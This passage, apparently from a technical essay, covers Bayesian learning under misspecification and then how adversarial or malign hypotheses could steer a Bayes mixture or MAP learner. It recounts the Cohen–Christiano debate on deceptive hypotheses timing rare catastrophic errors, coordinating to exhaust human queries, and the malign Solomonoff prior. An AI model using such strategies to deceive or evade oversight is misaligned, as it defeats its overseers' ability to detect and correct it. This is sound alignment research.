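The previous section's argument from the law of large numbers still applies when every hypothesis is wrong. The log posterior odds between two hypotheses shift toward the one with the smaller KL divergence from the truth, at an average rate per observation equal to the difference between their divergences. With a finite list of hypotheses and independent data, the posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, known as the KL-closest model. The MAP model and the mixture both converge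 to it.

The posterior can take much longer to concentrate on the closest model when every hypothesis is wrong than when one is true. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) gives an example with two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.2 hypothesis still fits at least as well as the 0.8 hypothesis after 50 tosses about one time in ten. If the true probability is 0.8, this practically never happens. The delay is only a nuisance with two hypotheses, but with infinitely many, there may always be a bad one that has fit the data well by luck so far, and the posterior may never concentrate on the closest model.

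### Classifiers that win by luck

*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves that this can happen. A learner has to predict a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each example comes with an infinite sequence of bits, and each bit has its own classifier, which predicts that the label equals that bit. Suppose classifier 0, the best one, is wrong 20 per cent of the time and all the others are wrong 35 per cent of the time.

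Seventy per cent of the examples are hard, and on these each bad classifier guesses at random, independently of the others. The remaining 30 per cent are easy, and every bad classifier gets them right. The good classifier has the same error rate on both kinds.

The prior falls off slowly enough that naming classifier number k takes only a little more than log₂ k bits. One version puts the classifiers in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, gives the a-th group a total weight of 1/(a(a + 1)), and divides that weight equally within the group. The good classifier can have any prior weight below one, even 99 per cent.

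Bayes' rule needs probabilities, and a classifier only outputs a label. Grünwald and Langford therefore give each classifier c an unknown error rate θ, with its own prior:

p(y | x) = 1 − θ if c(x) = y, and θ if c(x) ≠ y

For a classifier that gets a fraction e of m training examples wrong, the best choice of θ is e itself. Describing the labels then takes about m · H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). A lower training error always gives a shorter description, but the conversion assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example and that the other bits give no further information about the label. Here the other bits do give further information, because all the bad classifiers are right on easy examples.

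In a sample of 10,000 training examples, about 7,000 are hard, and a given bad classifier guesses all of those correctly with probability 2^(−7000). But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, and one of the first 2^7000 or so probably does so. Naming that classifier takes about 7,000 bits, plus a few dozen for the slower-growing terms in the prior, and the labels then need almost no further description because it has made no mistakes. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but describing its mistakes takes 10,000 × H(0.2), or about 7,219 bits. The lucky classifier therefore has the shorter total description, and its posterior weight is larger by a factor of more than 2^100.

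The lucky classifier is wrong on 35 per cent of new examples, like every other bad one, so it soon falls behind. But by 20,000 examples, another bad classifier has by chance labelled all 14,000 or so hard ones correctly, and its total code length is about 14,000 bits, against 14,439 for the good classifier. The learner keeps replacing one bad classifier with another and never settles on the good one, however much data it has.

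The good classifier with θ = 0.2 is the KL-closest model throughout, and it has enough prior weight that the posterior would concentrate on it in the realizable case. Grünwald and Langford also show that versions of the example still fail when the KL divergence between the truth and the closest model is arbitrarily small. In another version, the good classifier is the best possible, and the only false assumption is that its error rate is the same on all inputs.

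Several people told Grünwald and Langford that their example was unnatural, and they agree that it is unlikely to occur in practice. They defend the conversion to probabilities more firmly, because all three Bayesians they asked about handling these classifiers chose the same method. The learner could avoid the problem by letting the error rate vary with the input in every possible way, but this makes the set of models far larger and may require much more data. A prior that falls off faster also reduces the damage. For instance, if naming classifier k takes 2 log₂ k bits, this construction no longer causes the problem when the good classifier errs 20 per cent of the time, though it still does at 5 per cent. With a finite set of N classifiers, the problem lasts only until the number of training examples is well above log₂ N.

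### The limiting error under each rule

The worst-case error depends on how the learner uses the posterior. Grünwald and Langford show that the limiting error of two-part MDL and the MAP model can come arbitrarily close to H(μ)/2, where μ is the error of the best classifier. For μ = 0.2, this is 0.361. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) shows that the exact worst case for MDL is 1 − 2^(−H(μ)), or 0.394 for the same μ.

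In the worst case, using a classifier drawn at random from the posterior is no better. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) obtains the same worst-case error of 0.394 when the learner estimates a single noise level from the data. If the learner instead averages over noise levels, as a full Bayesian would, the error can still come close to 0.394, but nobody has proved that it can't go higher.

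The full Bayes classifier lets all the classifiers vote, weighting each vote by the classifier's posterior weight and by how reliable it seems. Grünwald and Langford change their construction so that the vote fails too. They make 40 per cent of examples hard, and on those the good classifier also guesses at random, so no vote can do better than chance. On easy examples the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones are all wrong together about 10 per cent of the time. The lucky classifiers still receive nearly all the posterior weight, and the vote's error comes arbitrarily close to 0.2586.

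| Rule, when the best classifier errs 20% of the time | Limiting error it can approach | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part MDL | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Random draw, one estimated noise level | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Random draw from the full posterior | 0.394 | none known |
| Full Bayes vote | 0.259 | 0.722, averaged over time |

The last ceiling has a short proof. Whenever the vote is wrong, the mixture gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least one bit. The mixture's total log loss is at most slightly more than the good classifier's, which is about m · H(μ) bits. So at most a fraction H(μ) of the votes can be wrong. When μ is 0.2, the ceiling is about 0.72, which isn't useful because tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5. When μ is 0.01, the ceiling is 0.081.

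Grünwald and Langford strongly suspect that the vote can do as badly as H(μ)/2. They stated this as a theorem in the conference version, *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004). They thank Marcus Hutter for finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem, and the journal paper proves only the smaller figure.

### Failures that only one rule has

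Averaging cancels independent mistakes, so making the vote fail took a special construction in which the bad classifiers make the same mistakes on the same easy examples. Zhu and Srebro use a simpler construction, with no easy or hard examples, in which every classifier errs independently of the others. Two-part MDL and a random draw both fail on it, but the vote should do very well. With such a slowly falling prior, the posterior is spread over a huge number of lucky classifiers, and most of them will be right about any given new example.

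The mixture also keeps a log-loss guarantee that the MAP model lacks. The inequality behind the previous section's bounds, ξ(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), holds for every hypothesis h, correct or not. On any data, the mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/w(h)).

The earlier coins at 0.4 and 0.6 show how the MAP model can fail here. Suppose the 0.4 coin has slightly more prior weight and the tosses alternate strictly, starting with heads. Whenever heads and tails are level, the 0.4 coin has the higher posterior probability, and the next toss is heads. The 0.6 coin then has the higher posterior probability, and the next toss is tails. The MAP model therefore gives every outcome a probability of 0.4. After 10,000 tosses its log loss is about 9,160, compared with about 7,140 for the mixture or for either coin used throughout.

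Averaging can also fail on its own. Grünwald and Langford describe three classifiers. On each example, one classifier, chosen at random, is right, and the other two are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time, but an equal vote is wrong half the time, because the other two outvote the first whenever they are wrong.

By log loss, the equal average is nevertheless better than any of the three. It can cost as little as 0.79 bits per example, against 0.92 for a single classifier. So the mixture can keep its promise about log loss and still make more wrong decisions than one model would. (If the learner keeps updating posterior weights on the three, one of them soon takes over by chance, as with the coins, and the error falls to a third. The problem lasts if the learner instead puts a prior on all possible blends of the three,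 since the equal blend is then the KL-closest model.)

### A heavier penalty for complexity

Lucky classifiers win because two-part MDL treats a bit spent on naming a classifier as no worse than a bit spent on describing its mistakes. Zhu and Srebro ask what happens if the learner multiplies the first cost by a factor λ and minimizes

λ · log₂(1/w(h)) + m · H(e)

Ordinary MDL has λ = 1. For any fixed λ, they derive the exact worst-case limiting error as a function of the best classifier's error. When the best classifier errs 20 per cent of the time, their formula gives these values:

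| λ | Worst-case limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.21 |

When λ is at least 1, the learner always does better than chance in the limit. When λ is below H(μ), which is 0.72 here, the learner may do worse than chance, and its error can approach 1 as λ goes to zero. No fixed λ brings the error down to 0.20.

This happens because a fixed penalty per bit never fully prevents the learner from choosing a bad classifier that fits the training data by luck. Naming the best-fitting of the first 2^b bad classifiers takes about b bits. Luck lowers its training error by an amount proportional to √(b/m), which shortens the description of m labels by an amount proportional to √(bm). The penalty for naming it is λb. Because √b grows more slowly than b, the saving exceeds the penalty only while b is below roughly m/λ². At that limit, the classifier's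 training error is about 1/λ lower than its true error, and more data don't reduce this gap.

The penalty therefore has to grow with the sample. If the good classifier takes K bits to name, Zhu and Srebro bound the learner's expected excess error by a constant times

1/λ + λ(K + log m)/m

plus a term that shrinks like 1/√m, apart from logarithms. The first term comes from overfitting and the second from favouring simple classifiers too strongly. They balance when λ is about √(m/(K + log m)), which is roughly the square root of the sample size. Both then shrink at about the rate 1/√m, and the learner does as well as the good classifier in the limit. In fact, any λ that grows without bound but more slowly than m/log m is enough. If λ is more than about ten times m, the prior overwhelms the data, and the error can approach one half.

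The square root also appears in an older method that Grünwald and Langford had already shown to be consistent. It picks the classifier with the smallest upper bound on its true error. That bound is the training error plus about √(ln(1/w)/2m). The failure comes from weighing simplicity against fit as if one of the models were true. It is not in itself evidence against choosing a single model, because the older method also chooses one.

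When one of the models is true, λ = 1 eventually finds the good classifier. But Zhu and Srebro point out that no fixed number of examples is enough for all problems of this kind.

### Regression with too many easy points

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen look for the same failure in an everyday method. Their learner fits a curve to points (x, y) using polynomials of degree 0 to 50. Each model assumes normally distributed noise around the curve, with the same variance at every x.

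Each data point depends on a coin toss. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which belongs to the simplest model, and the prior gives that model substantial weight. The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on this line, so one would expect them to help.

Data points at (0, 0) can make Bayesian predictions worse. When about 50 of 100 data points are at (0, 0), the posterior puts most of its weight on high-degree polynomials, and the average curve swings far from zero. If the learner discards those points, ordinary Bayes fits well. The main experiments use independent random inputs instead of powers of x. Van Ommen reports that in these experiments, standard Bayesian averaging has about three times the squared error of the best model over the first 100 observations. Grünwald and van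 Ommen find that both Bayesian model selection and Bayesian averaging fail.

Van Ommen traces this to the difference between log loss and squared error. For a single model with a given noise level, lower log loss means lower squared error, but this is not true of a mixture, which is not itself one of the models. After 50 observations, the mixture's forecast at x = 0 is very narrow, which gives it very low log loss on half of the data. Elsewhere its curve is in the wrong place, but the resulting increase in log loss is somewhat smaller than the reduction at x = 0. The mixture therefore has lower overall log loss than the best single model, even though it predicts y much less accurately.

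Van Ommen calls this "hypercompression", and a learner can treat it as a warning that the models may all be wrong. If one of the models were true, the chance that the mixture would beat it by K or more units of log loss would be at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture was ahead of the best model by more than 30 units after about 90 observations. A learner who believed the prior would have given this a chance of less than one in ten trillion.

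### Slower learning

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

w_η(h | x) ∝ w(h) · h(x)^η

Statisticians call the result a generalized or tempered posterior. With η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the weights stay at the prior. Lowering η changes the balance between fit and complexity in the same way as raising λ to 1/η. In the classifier example, halving the learning rate halves the good classifier's 7,219-bit penalty for mistakes but doesn't change the 7,000 bits needed to name the lucky classifier, so the lucky classifier no longer wins.

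With the two wrong coins, a learning rate η of 0.01 shrinks typical log odds of 40 to 0.4. The weights are then about 60 and 40 per cent, and the forecast is 0.52 instead of nearly 0.6. However, the low rate also slows learning when one of the hypotheses is right. If the 0.6 coin is true, ordinary Bayes takes about 57 tosses on average to give it odds of 99 to 1, compared with about 5,700 when η = 0.01.

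Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm picks the learning rate from the data. For each candidate η, it adds up the expected log loss from predicting each observation with a single model drawn from the generalized posterior based on the earlier observations. It then chooses the η with the lowest total. The algorithm uses a drawn model because a mixture can predict better than the best model in the class, while a drawn model can't on average. A low total therefore means that most of the weight is on models that predict well individually.

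In the regression experiments, SafeBayes usually chose an η of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. When the models were correct, it did almost as well as ordinary Bayes. Estimating η along with the other unknowns by Bayesian methods did not work, because the estimate was still too high.

The same test can reveal that both coin models are wrong. The posterior usually looks very confident at any given time, but the log odds return to zero about √n times in n tosses. Each time, the two coins have equal weight again, and a coin drawn from the posterior predicts worse than the mixture. Van Ommen argues that the total gap in performance grows like √n, while a learner who believed one of the hypotheses would expect it to grow far more slowly.

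There are good reasons to doubt that everyone should lower the learning rate. Van Ommen says that ordinary Bayes is the right choice for log loss, and so for data compression, even when the models are wrong. Van Ommen also concedes that nobody knows how often real data cause this kind of trouble. Lowering the learning rate also doesn't fix the models, and it is often better to build new ones.

Zhu and colleagues show that, in their setting, where 1/λ acts as a learning rate, any rate fixed in advance leaves some worst-case error however much data arrive. The rate has to fall as the sample grows. They prove that lowering it works when the learner estimates one noise level, but whether it works for the full Bayesian posterior is an open question. They also show that lowering the rate is equivalent to using a prior that gives more probability to noisier labels the larger the sample is. I find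 it hard to see how anyone could sincerely hold such a prior. I think this is a serious objection to calling the method Bayesian, though not to using it.

### Stacking

Stacking drops posterior weights altogether. The learner first obtains each model's forecast for every observation, using parameters fitted without that observation. It then looks for weights v₁, v₂ and so on, non-negative and adding up to one, that give the combined forecast the best total score:

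maximize Σ_i log [ v₁ h₁(y_i) + v₂ h₂(y_i) + … ]

For the two coins, stacking forecasts heads with probability 0.4 + 0.2v, where v is the weight on the 0.6 coin, chosen so that the forecast equals the observed share of heads. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, v is typically within 0.025 of one half and the forecast within 0.005 of the truth. More data bring this forecast closer to 0.5, whereas they drove the forecast based on posterior weights away from it.

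Bayesian averaging and stacking multiply and average in opposite orders. A Bayesian learner multiplies each hypothesis's probabilities over the whole sequence and then averages the results, which assumes that a single hypothesis produced every toss. In stacking, the learner averages the hypotheses' forecasts for each toss and then multiplies across tosses. A model's posterior weight therefore measures the evidence that it alone is true, while its stacking weight measures what it adds to the other models. If someone lists the same model twice, the best stacked forecast stays the same, but a Bayes mixture with equal prior weights shifts towards the duplicated model.

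When one of the hypotheses is true and clearly different from the rest, stacking also eventually gives it nearly all the weight, so the two methods disagree mainly when every model is wrong. Stacking's weights can overfit when there are very many models, and they reflect only the errors the models have made so far.

The choice of score also affects the error rate. Stacking the three classifiers from Grünwald and Langford's example by log score gives them equal weights and is wrong half the time, whereas stacking them by the number of wrong labels uses just one and is wrong a third of the time. Grünwald and van Ommen met a similar problem when they set the penalty strength in their regressions by cross-validation, which also scores forecasts on held-out data. With the noise level fixed, scoring by squared error gave a method very close to SafeBayes, but scoring by log loss did not work.

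## How much control an adversarial hypothesis gains under each rule

The previous section covered hypotheses that were wrong by accident. When a hypothesis is adversarial, meaning its errors are deliberate, the damage depends on how far it can move the learner's forecast. In a Bayes mixture, it can move the forecast by at most its posterior weight. Under the MAP rule, it has no influence until it has the most weight, and then it determines the whole forecast.

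### How far one hypothesis can move the forecast

Let ε be the adversary's posterior weight, p the probability it gives to some event, and q the weighted average of the probabilities that all the other hypotheses give. The mixture's forecast is

(1 − ε) · q + ε · p = q + ε · (p − q)

Since p and q both lie between 0 and 1, the adversary can't move the forecast by more than ε. The same holds for a group of adversaries if ε is their total weight. The bound applies to any event, including one in the distant future, so ε also limits the total variation distance between the mixture's predictions with and without the adversary.

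Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) announced a paper on learning to imitate a person. In the comments, AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered a learner that chooses whichever of two answers has more weight behind it. If one answer leads by more than ε, adversarial hypotheses with a total weight of ε can't be the reason, because that answer would still lead without them.

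An adversarial hypothesis has less power to hide a danger than to invent one. Suppose its weight ε in the mixture is 0.05. If the other hypotheses put the chance of a flood at 0.5, it can lower the mixture's forecast only to 0.475. If they put the chance at one in a million, it can raise the forecast to about 0.05, which is 50,000 times as high.

An adversary's weight can also grow while it predicts correctly. Suppose adversaries have a total prior weight of 0.001, the truth has 2^(−20) (about one in a million), and ordinary wrong hypotheses have the rest. As the data rule out the ordinary wrong hypotheses, the adversaries' total weight stays about a thousand times that of the truth, so it rises to 99.9 per cent.

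On average, though, adversarial hypotheses can't gain weight relative to the true one. Cohen points out that the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight never rises in expectation. If a single adversarial hypothesis has a twentieth of the true one's weight, a standard inequality implies that the chance of its weight ever matching the true one's is at most one in twenty.

### One heavy adversary among many honest hypotheses

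Suppose one adversarial hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.05, and 95 honest hypotheses have 0.01 each. The honest hypotheses all assign a probability of 0.5 to a flood tomorrow, and the adversarial one assigns zero. The adversarial hypothesis has the largest weight, so it is the MAP model and the MAP forecast is zero. The mixture's forecast is 0.475, and anyone who would evacuate at 0.5 would almost certainly evacuate at 0.475.

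If the 95 honest hypotheses are duplicates, like the two weather hypotheses earlier, merging them would put them in the lead.

If the honest hypotheses are different from one another, the mixture's advantage may not last. Suppose that, before the flood question comes up, the data refute all the honest hypotheses except the true one, and the adversary predicts correctly throughout. The adversary still has five times the weight of the true hypothesis, but only those two remain, so it now has 83 per cent of the total. The mixture's flood forecast is then 0.083. More data have made the mixture behave more like the MAP model, which in this case is the adversary.

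### Many light adversaries against one honest hypothesis

Suppose 600 adversarial hypotheses have a weight of 0.001 each, and one honest hypothesis has a weight of 0.4. The MAP model is the honest hypothesis, which has 400 times the weight of any rival. The adversarial hypotheses together have 60 per cent of the weight, so the mixture is safe only if their predictions differ.

If the honest hypothesis assigns a flood a probability of 0.5 and all 600 adversaries assign it zero, the mixture's forecast is 0.2. If only one adversary assigns zero and the rest match the honest hypothesis, the forecast is 0.4995. If half the adversaries assign zero and half assign one, their errors cancel and the forecast is 0.5.

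The MAP rule is safe here only while the honest hypothesis leads. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) and the discussion below it give an example of how the honest hypothesis could lose its lead. Several hypotheses predict the behaviour of a woman called Sally, each with gaps. The honest one, Ted, happens to predict her opinions on flowers correctly, and a malign one, Jerry, her opinions on butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life, and Ted falls behind through bad luck, even if its predictions improve quickly afterwards. With the weights above, Jerry would overtake Ted after nine remarks about butter if it had given each one twice the probability that Ted did.

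Demski used the example against a rule that consults the top hundred hypotheses, but a rule that consults only the top one is more vulnerable. Cohen replied that there should also be an honest hypothesis that knows about butter and a malign one that knows about flowers, so such luck should help honest and malign hypotheses equally. This seems right if the learner searches every reasonable hypothesis, but Cohen conceded that a less exhaustive search might miss the honest version.

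### A light adversary that predicts an enormous loss

A single adversary with a weight of 0.001 can move the mixture's forecast by at most a tenth of a percentage point, yet it may still control the decision. Suppose all the other hypotheses expect a loss of 10 from staying at home and 100 from evacuating. The adversary predicts a loss of a million from staying and none from evacuating. The mixture's expected losses are

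staying: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,010

evacuating: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 0 = 99.9

A learner using the mixture evacuates, and one using the MAP model stays. If losses can't exceed some maximum L, an adversarial hypothesis with posterior probability ε can make the mixture choose an action that is worse under the other hypotheses by at most εL/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.001 and L at a million, that is about 1,001. If losses have no maximum, the adversarial hypothesis can make the mixture choose any action by predicting a large enough loss from the alternatives.

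Under the MAP rule, the learner ignores this threat, but it would also ignore a true warning. Suppose the hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 is not adversarial and the flood is a real possibility. The calculation is the same, and evacuating is now the right decision by the learner's own probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) starts from the difficulty that plausible hypotheses can predict very different outcomes and nobody knows which is right. Past data can't separate the true warning from the false one if both hypotheses have made the same predictions so far.

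| Case | Adversary's control under MAP | Adversary's control in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary at 0.05, 95 honest hypotheses at 0.01 | All of the forecast | 5%, rising to 83% if only one honest hypothesis survives |
| 600 adversaries at 0.001, one honest hypothesis at 0.4 | None | 0.1% if they err separately, 60% if they err together |
| One adversary at 0.001 predicting a loss of a million | None | 0.1% of the forecast, but possibly the whole decision |

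Posterior sampling would give a single adversary complete control, but only with a probability equal to its weight and only until the next draw.

### Few errors at the worst times

The mixture's total error is at most about 14 when the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, which is a strong guarantee if every prediction matters equally. Demski argues that someone can trust a prior for prediction without trusting it for decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary selects them.

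Suppose a learner makes a million predictions. An error on any of ten important ones adds a million to its loss, and an error on any other adds 1. If the learner makes ten errors, its accuracy is 99.999 per cent wherever they fall. Its loss is about 110 on average if the errors fall at random, and ten million if they fall on the ten important predictions.

Demski lists weighting each error by its importance as one possible way to define the problem. This measures harm better, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the largest weight is a million, a bound of 14 becomes 14 million, which allows an error on every important step. Demski says that measuring expected utility instead of accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either, because expected utility is still an average over some assumed distribution of situations.

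In the discussion, Demski says the quality of a prior is mostly a matter of averages and long-run frequencies, for which statisticians have good tools. Adversarial errors are one-time events, and Demski thinks they need new concepts. The existing bounds are still useful where no single decision matters very much, because an adversary then has to err many times to do serious damage, and it loses weight as it does so.

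### What an observed error does to the adversary's weight

Suppose all 600 adversaries in the second case gave the outcome a probability of 0.01 and the honest hypothesis gave it 0.99. Bayes' rule then cuts the adversaries' share of the weight from 60 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If they had given the outcome a probability of zero, they would have permanently lost all their weight.

In reply to Demski, Cohen stresses that a malign model can err only once before the learner discards it. This is reassuring if the learner can recover from one bad decision, but if the decision is irreversible, the learner discards the model too late to prevent the harm.

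The learner may also never correct the adversary, because it can only penalize predictions about what it observes. When the adversary predicted a loss of a million from staying at home, the learner evacuated and never found out what would have happened if it had stayed. The adversary keeps its weight and can produce the same false warning next time. Cohen notes this exception in the earlier discussion. An adversary that predicts what a person will do can err only once, but in reinforcement learning it can err repeatedly about actions the agent does not take.

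An adversary loses less weight from small errors than from large ones. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5 at every step, and the adversary is the MAP model, with a hundred times the weight of the true model. The table shows how long the adversary stays in the lead on average, depending on the probability it assigns to the event.

| Adversary's forecast | Steps before it loses the lead | Total shift in the forecast |
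|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.40 | 226 | 23 |
| 0.49 | 23,000 | 230 |

Errors of 0.1 and errors of 0.01 add up to about the same total squared error, as with the nearly fair coins earlier, but the smaller errors produce a total shift ten times larger. This matters when small shifts add up, as they would if the learner priced thousands of bets. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano mentions small shifts in probability as one form treachery could take. Cohen has a related worry about extending results from deterministic to probabilistic hypotheses, because errors that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum.

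An adversary can sometimes regain weight. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster who takes a weighted average of two experts' yes-or-no predictions. After every round, the forecaster multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a fixed factor below one. One expert is honest and is right with probability μ. The other is malicious, knows the outcome in advance and chooses whether to lie. When the malicious expert lies and the honest one is right, the forecaster's error equals the malicious expert's share of the weight, just as in the mixture.

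The experts' shares of the weight change only when they disagree. The malicious expert then loses share if it lied and gains share if it told the truth. Etesami and colleagues show that if the malicious expert has to fix all its predictions at the start, always lying is close to the best it can do. The forecaster's average error then approaches 1 − μ, the same as if it followed the honest expert alone.

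*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) shows that a malicious expert does more damage if it can react to events. Suppose the honest expert is right with probability μ = 0.9, each mistake halves an expert's weight, and the two experts start with equal weight. The malicious expert lies whenever it holds half the total weight. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's share falls to a third. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its share to one half. By the paper's formula, this strategy raises the forecaster's average error from 0.1 to 0.115, and no strategy can raise it above 0.19 in the long run. The paper also proves that an adaptive version of the forecasting rule is asymptotically optimal against such an expert.

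Every round counts equally in this model, so it is of little use for understanding a single catastrophic lie, but it does show how an adversary can keep its influence indefinitely. The malicious expert recovers its influence by being right about things that the honest expert gets wrong. On average, a hypothesis can't recover this way against the true process, but it can against an honest hypothesis that is only a good approximation, like Ted.

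### Hypotheses that each err at a different step

In the discussion under Cohen's post, Christiano gives an example of how badly a large group of adversarial hypotheses could behave. He imagines N hypotheses about what a person would do, one of them correct, and a system that has to make N decisions. On one decision, and nobody knows in advance which, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, a different bad hypothesis treats the right action as catastrophic, while all the other hypotheses get it right.

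On each of the N decisions, a single hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The hypothesis that disagrees is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the only one that is right. Christiano concluded that the system would have to ask the person about all N decisions, or roughly 1/w questions if the correct hypothesis has weight w. He thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a correct model of a person, in which case the system could never ask enough questions.

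Cohen agreed with the conclusion but noted that the data would rule out some of the bad hypotheses along the way. Cohen also related the example to the difference between the error bounds, which are logarithmic in 1/w for full Bayesian prediction and linear in 1/w for the MAP model.

In this example, a learner starts with a thousand hypotheses of almost equal weight, sees the right answer after each decision, and faces the catastrophic decision at number 500. The mixture gets the first 499 decisions right because only one hypothesis objects each time, and it has little weight. By decision 500, the data have refuted 499 bad hypotheses, leaving the correct one and 500 bad ones. The mixture therefore gives the right action a probability of 1/501. Its log loss on that decision is 6.2, out of a total of 6.9 over all the decisions.

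Under the MAP rule, the result depends on tiny differences in weight. In the worst case, the leading hypothesis is always the next one to raise a false alarm, so the learner is wrong 499 times and then makes the catastrophic choice. The mixture makes one serious error instead of 500, which is the difference Cohen describes, but that one error is the catastrophic choice.

### Would adversaries spread out or collide?

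The MAP rule makes more mistakes when adversaries err at different times, whereas the mixture makes more when they err together. Adversaries that err one at a time resemble the switching sequences described earlier, which repeatedly misled the MAP rule but hardly moved the mixture. If they all make the same error at once, the MAP rule makes only one mistake, because it then discards them all, but the mixture makes that mistake too.

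Cohen and Christiano disagreed about which to expect. They were mainly concerned with how often a system would need to ask a person for help, so errors at many separate steps were the worse case. They treated each adversarial hypothesis as an agent that chooses when to act, because these hypotheses contain agents with goals.

Cohen called Christiano's example preposterous as a picture of early learning. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half the hypotheses that outweigh the truth would have predicted something else. Each observation would remove a large fraction of the wrong hypotheses, so the number of errors would be logarithmic. If this phase ever ended, the remaining hypotheses would mainly be competent adversaries. The truth's weight would then be roughly the ratio of its prior weight to theirs, which could be far larger than 2^(−10^14).

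Cohen also expected many of the survivors to collide. Some moments are much better than others for influencing the world, so adversaries with different goals should often choose the same one. Spreading out would use up the people available to answer questions, which would help the adversaries as a group. But Cohen regards this as a public good, for which no individual adversary has a reason to pay. (Cohen adds that adversaries with different goals need to make different false predictions. For the mixture, that makes a collision less dangerous because it divides their weight among several answers.)

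Christiano answered that an adversary would avoid a crowded moment out of self-interest. If the chance of discovery is 99.99 per cent at the best moment and low at another, the other moment is the better choice. Christiano compared this to firms that can sell in many countries, which won't all crowd into the most attractive one until nobody makes a profit. If there are two billion competent adversaries and the system can ask only a billion questions, at least one of the two billion best opportunities has at most an even chance of triggering a question. The system should expect to lose at least half of what is at stake there.

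Cohen objected that the adversaries choose before the system does, and their disagreement prompts it to ask for help, so it doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous. As long as the system takes an honest hypothesis into account, any adversary with enough weight to matter triggers a request for help when it errs, even if others err at the same time. The risk therefore doesn't rise when many adversaries err together. Cohen compares adversaries that go first to soldiers facing certain death so that those behind them can win, and asks which of them would volunteer.

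Cohen's objection seems sound for a system that always asks when a serious disagreement arises. Christiano's argument applies again if the system can ask only a fixed number of questions, because enough errors would use them up. Neither argument applies directly to a plain mixture, which doesn't ask anyone. In a mixture, an adversarial hypothesis with little posterior weight gains almost nothing from erring alone, unless it predicts an enormous loss, so it has a different reason to err when other hypotheses do.

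Evan Hubinger, another participant, asked why the adversaries shouldn't coordinate by all predicting correctly until the learner stopped consulting the true hypothesis, then erring together. Cohen replied that they have only one chance and can't affect one another, and that any adversary that broke the arrangement would still benefit from the others' restraint. Hubinger pointed out that some hypotheses cooperate unconditionally, even if doing so isn't sensible. Cohen agreed but expected such hypotheses to need longer descriptions and so have less weight.

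Adversaries might also cooperate because their goals overlap. A commenter named Ofer suggested that an adversary might prefer a random other adversary taking control to a tiny chance of taking control itself. Cohen thought few would, since an adversary would probably value a world optimized for another adversary's goals as little as one optimized for ours.

Late in the exchange, Cohen noticed that the number of adversaries matters more than the weight of any one of them. Even if a single adversary has a thousand times the weight of the truth, the system needs to ask only one question to stop it. Christiano replied, and Cohen granted, that a heavy adversary implies many lighter ones. If an adversary's description is 100 bits shorter than the intended model's, adding useless bits to it gives around 2^100 different adversaries that are all still simpler than the intended model.

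## Whether an adversarial hypothesis could be the most probable one

An agent that acts on its MAP model is safe as long as some honest hypothesis outweighs every adversarial one. Under Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an honest hypothesis must be the shortest of those that have predicted equally well. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that an adversarial hypothesis might be shorter, even though it seems to need everything an honest one has, plus a plan to deceive. In his argument, the shortest program that predicts our data might simulate another universe whose inhabitants have worked out what our data are. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten later posts on the question, which reach different conclusions.

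### The malign prior argument

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) introduces the idea with an awkward programming language that works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. So the shortest way to write almost anything in the awkward language is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the awkward language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

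Suppose a learner uses Solomonoff's prior to predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the keyboard. The second program may be shorter, because the early universe may be simpler to describe than a room and the prior doesn't penalize running time, but picking out one keyboard still takes many bits. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write what the person types in the place where the program reads its output.

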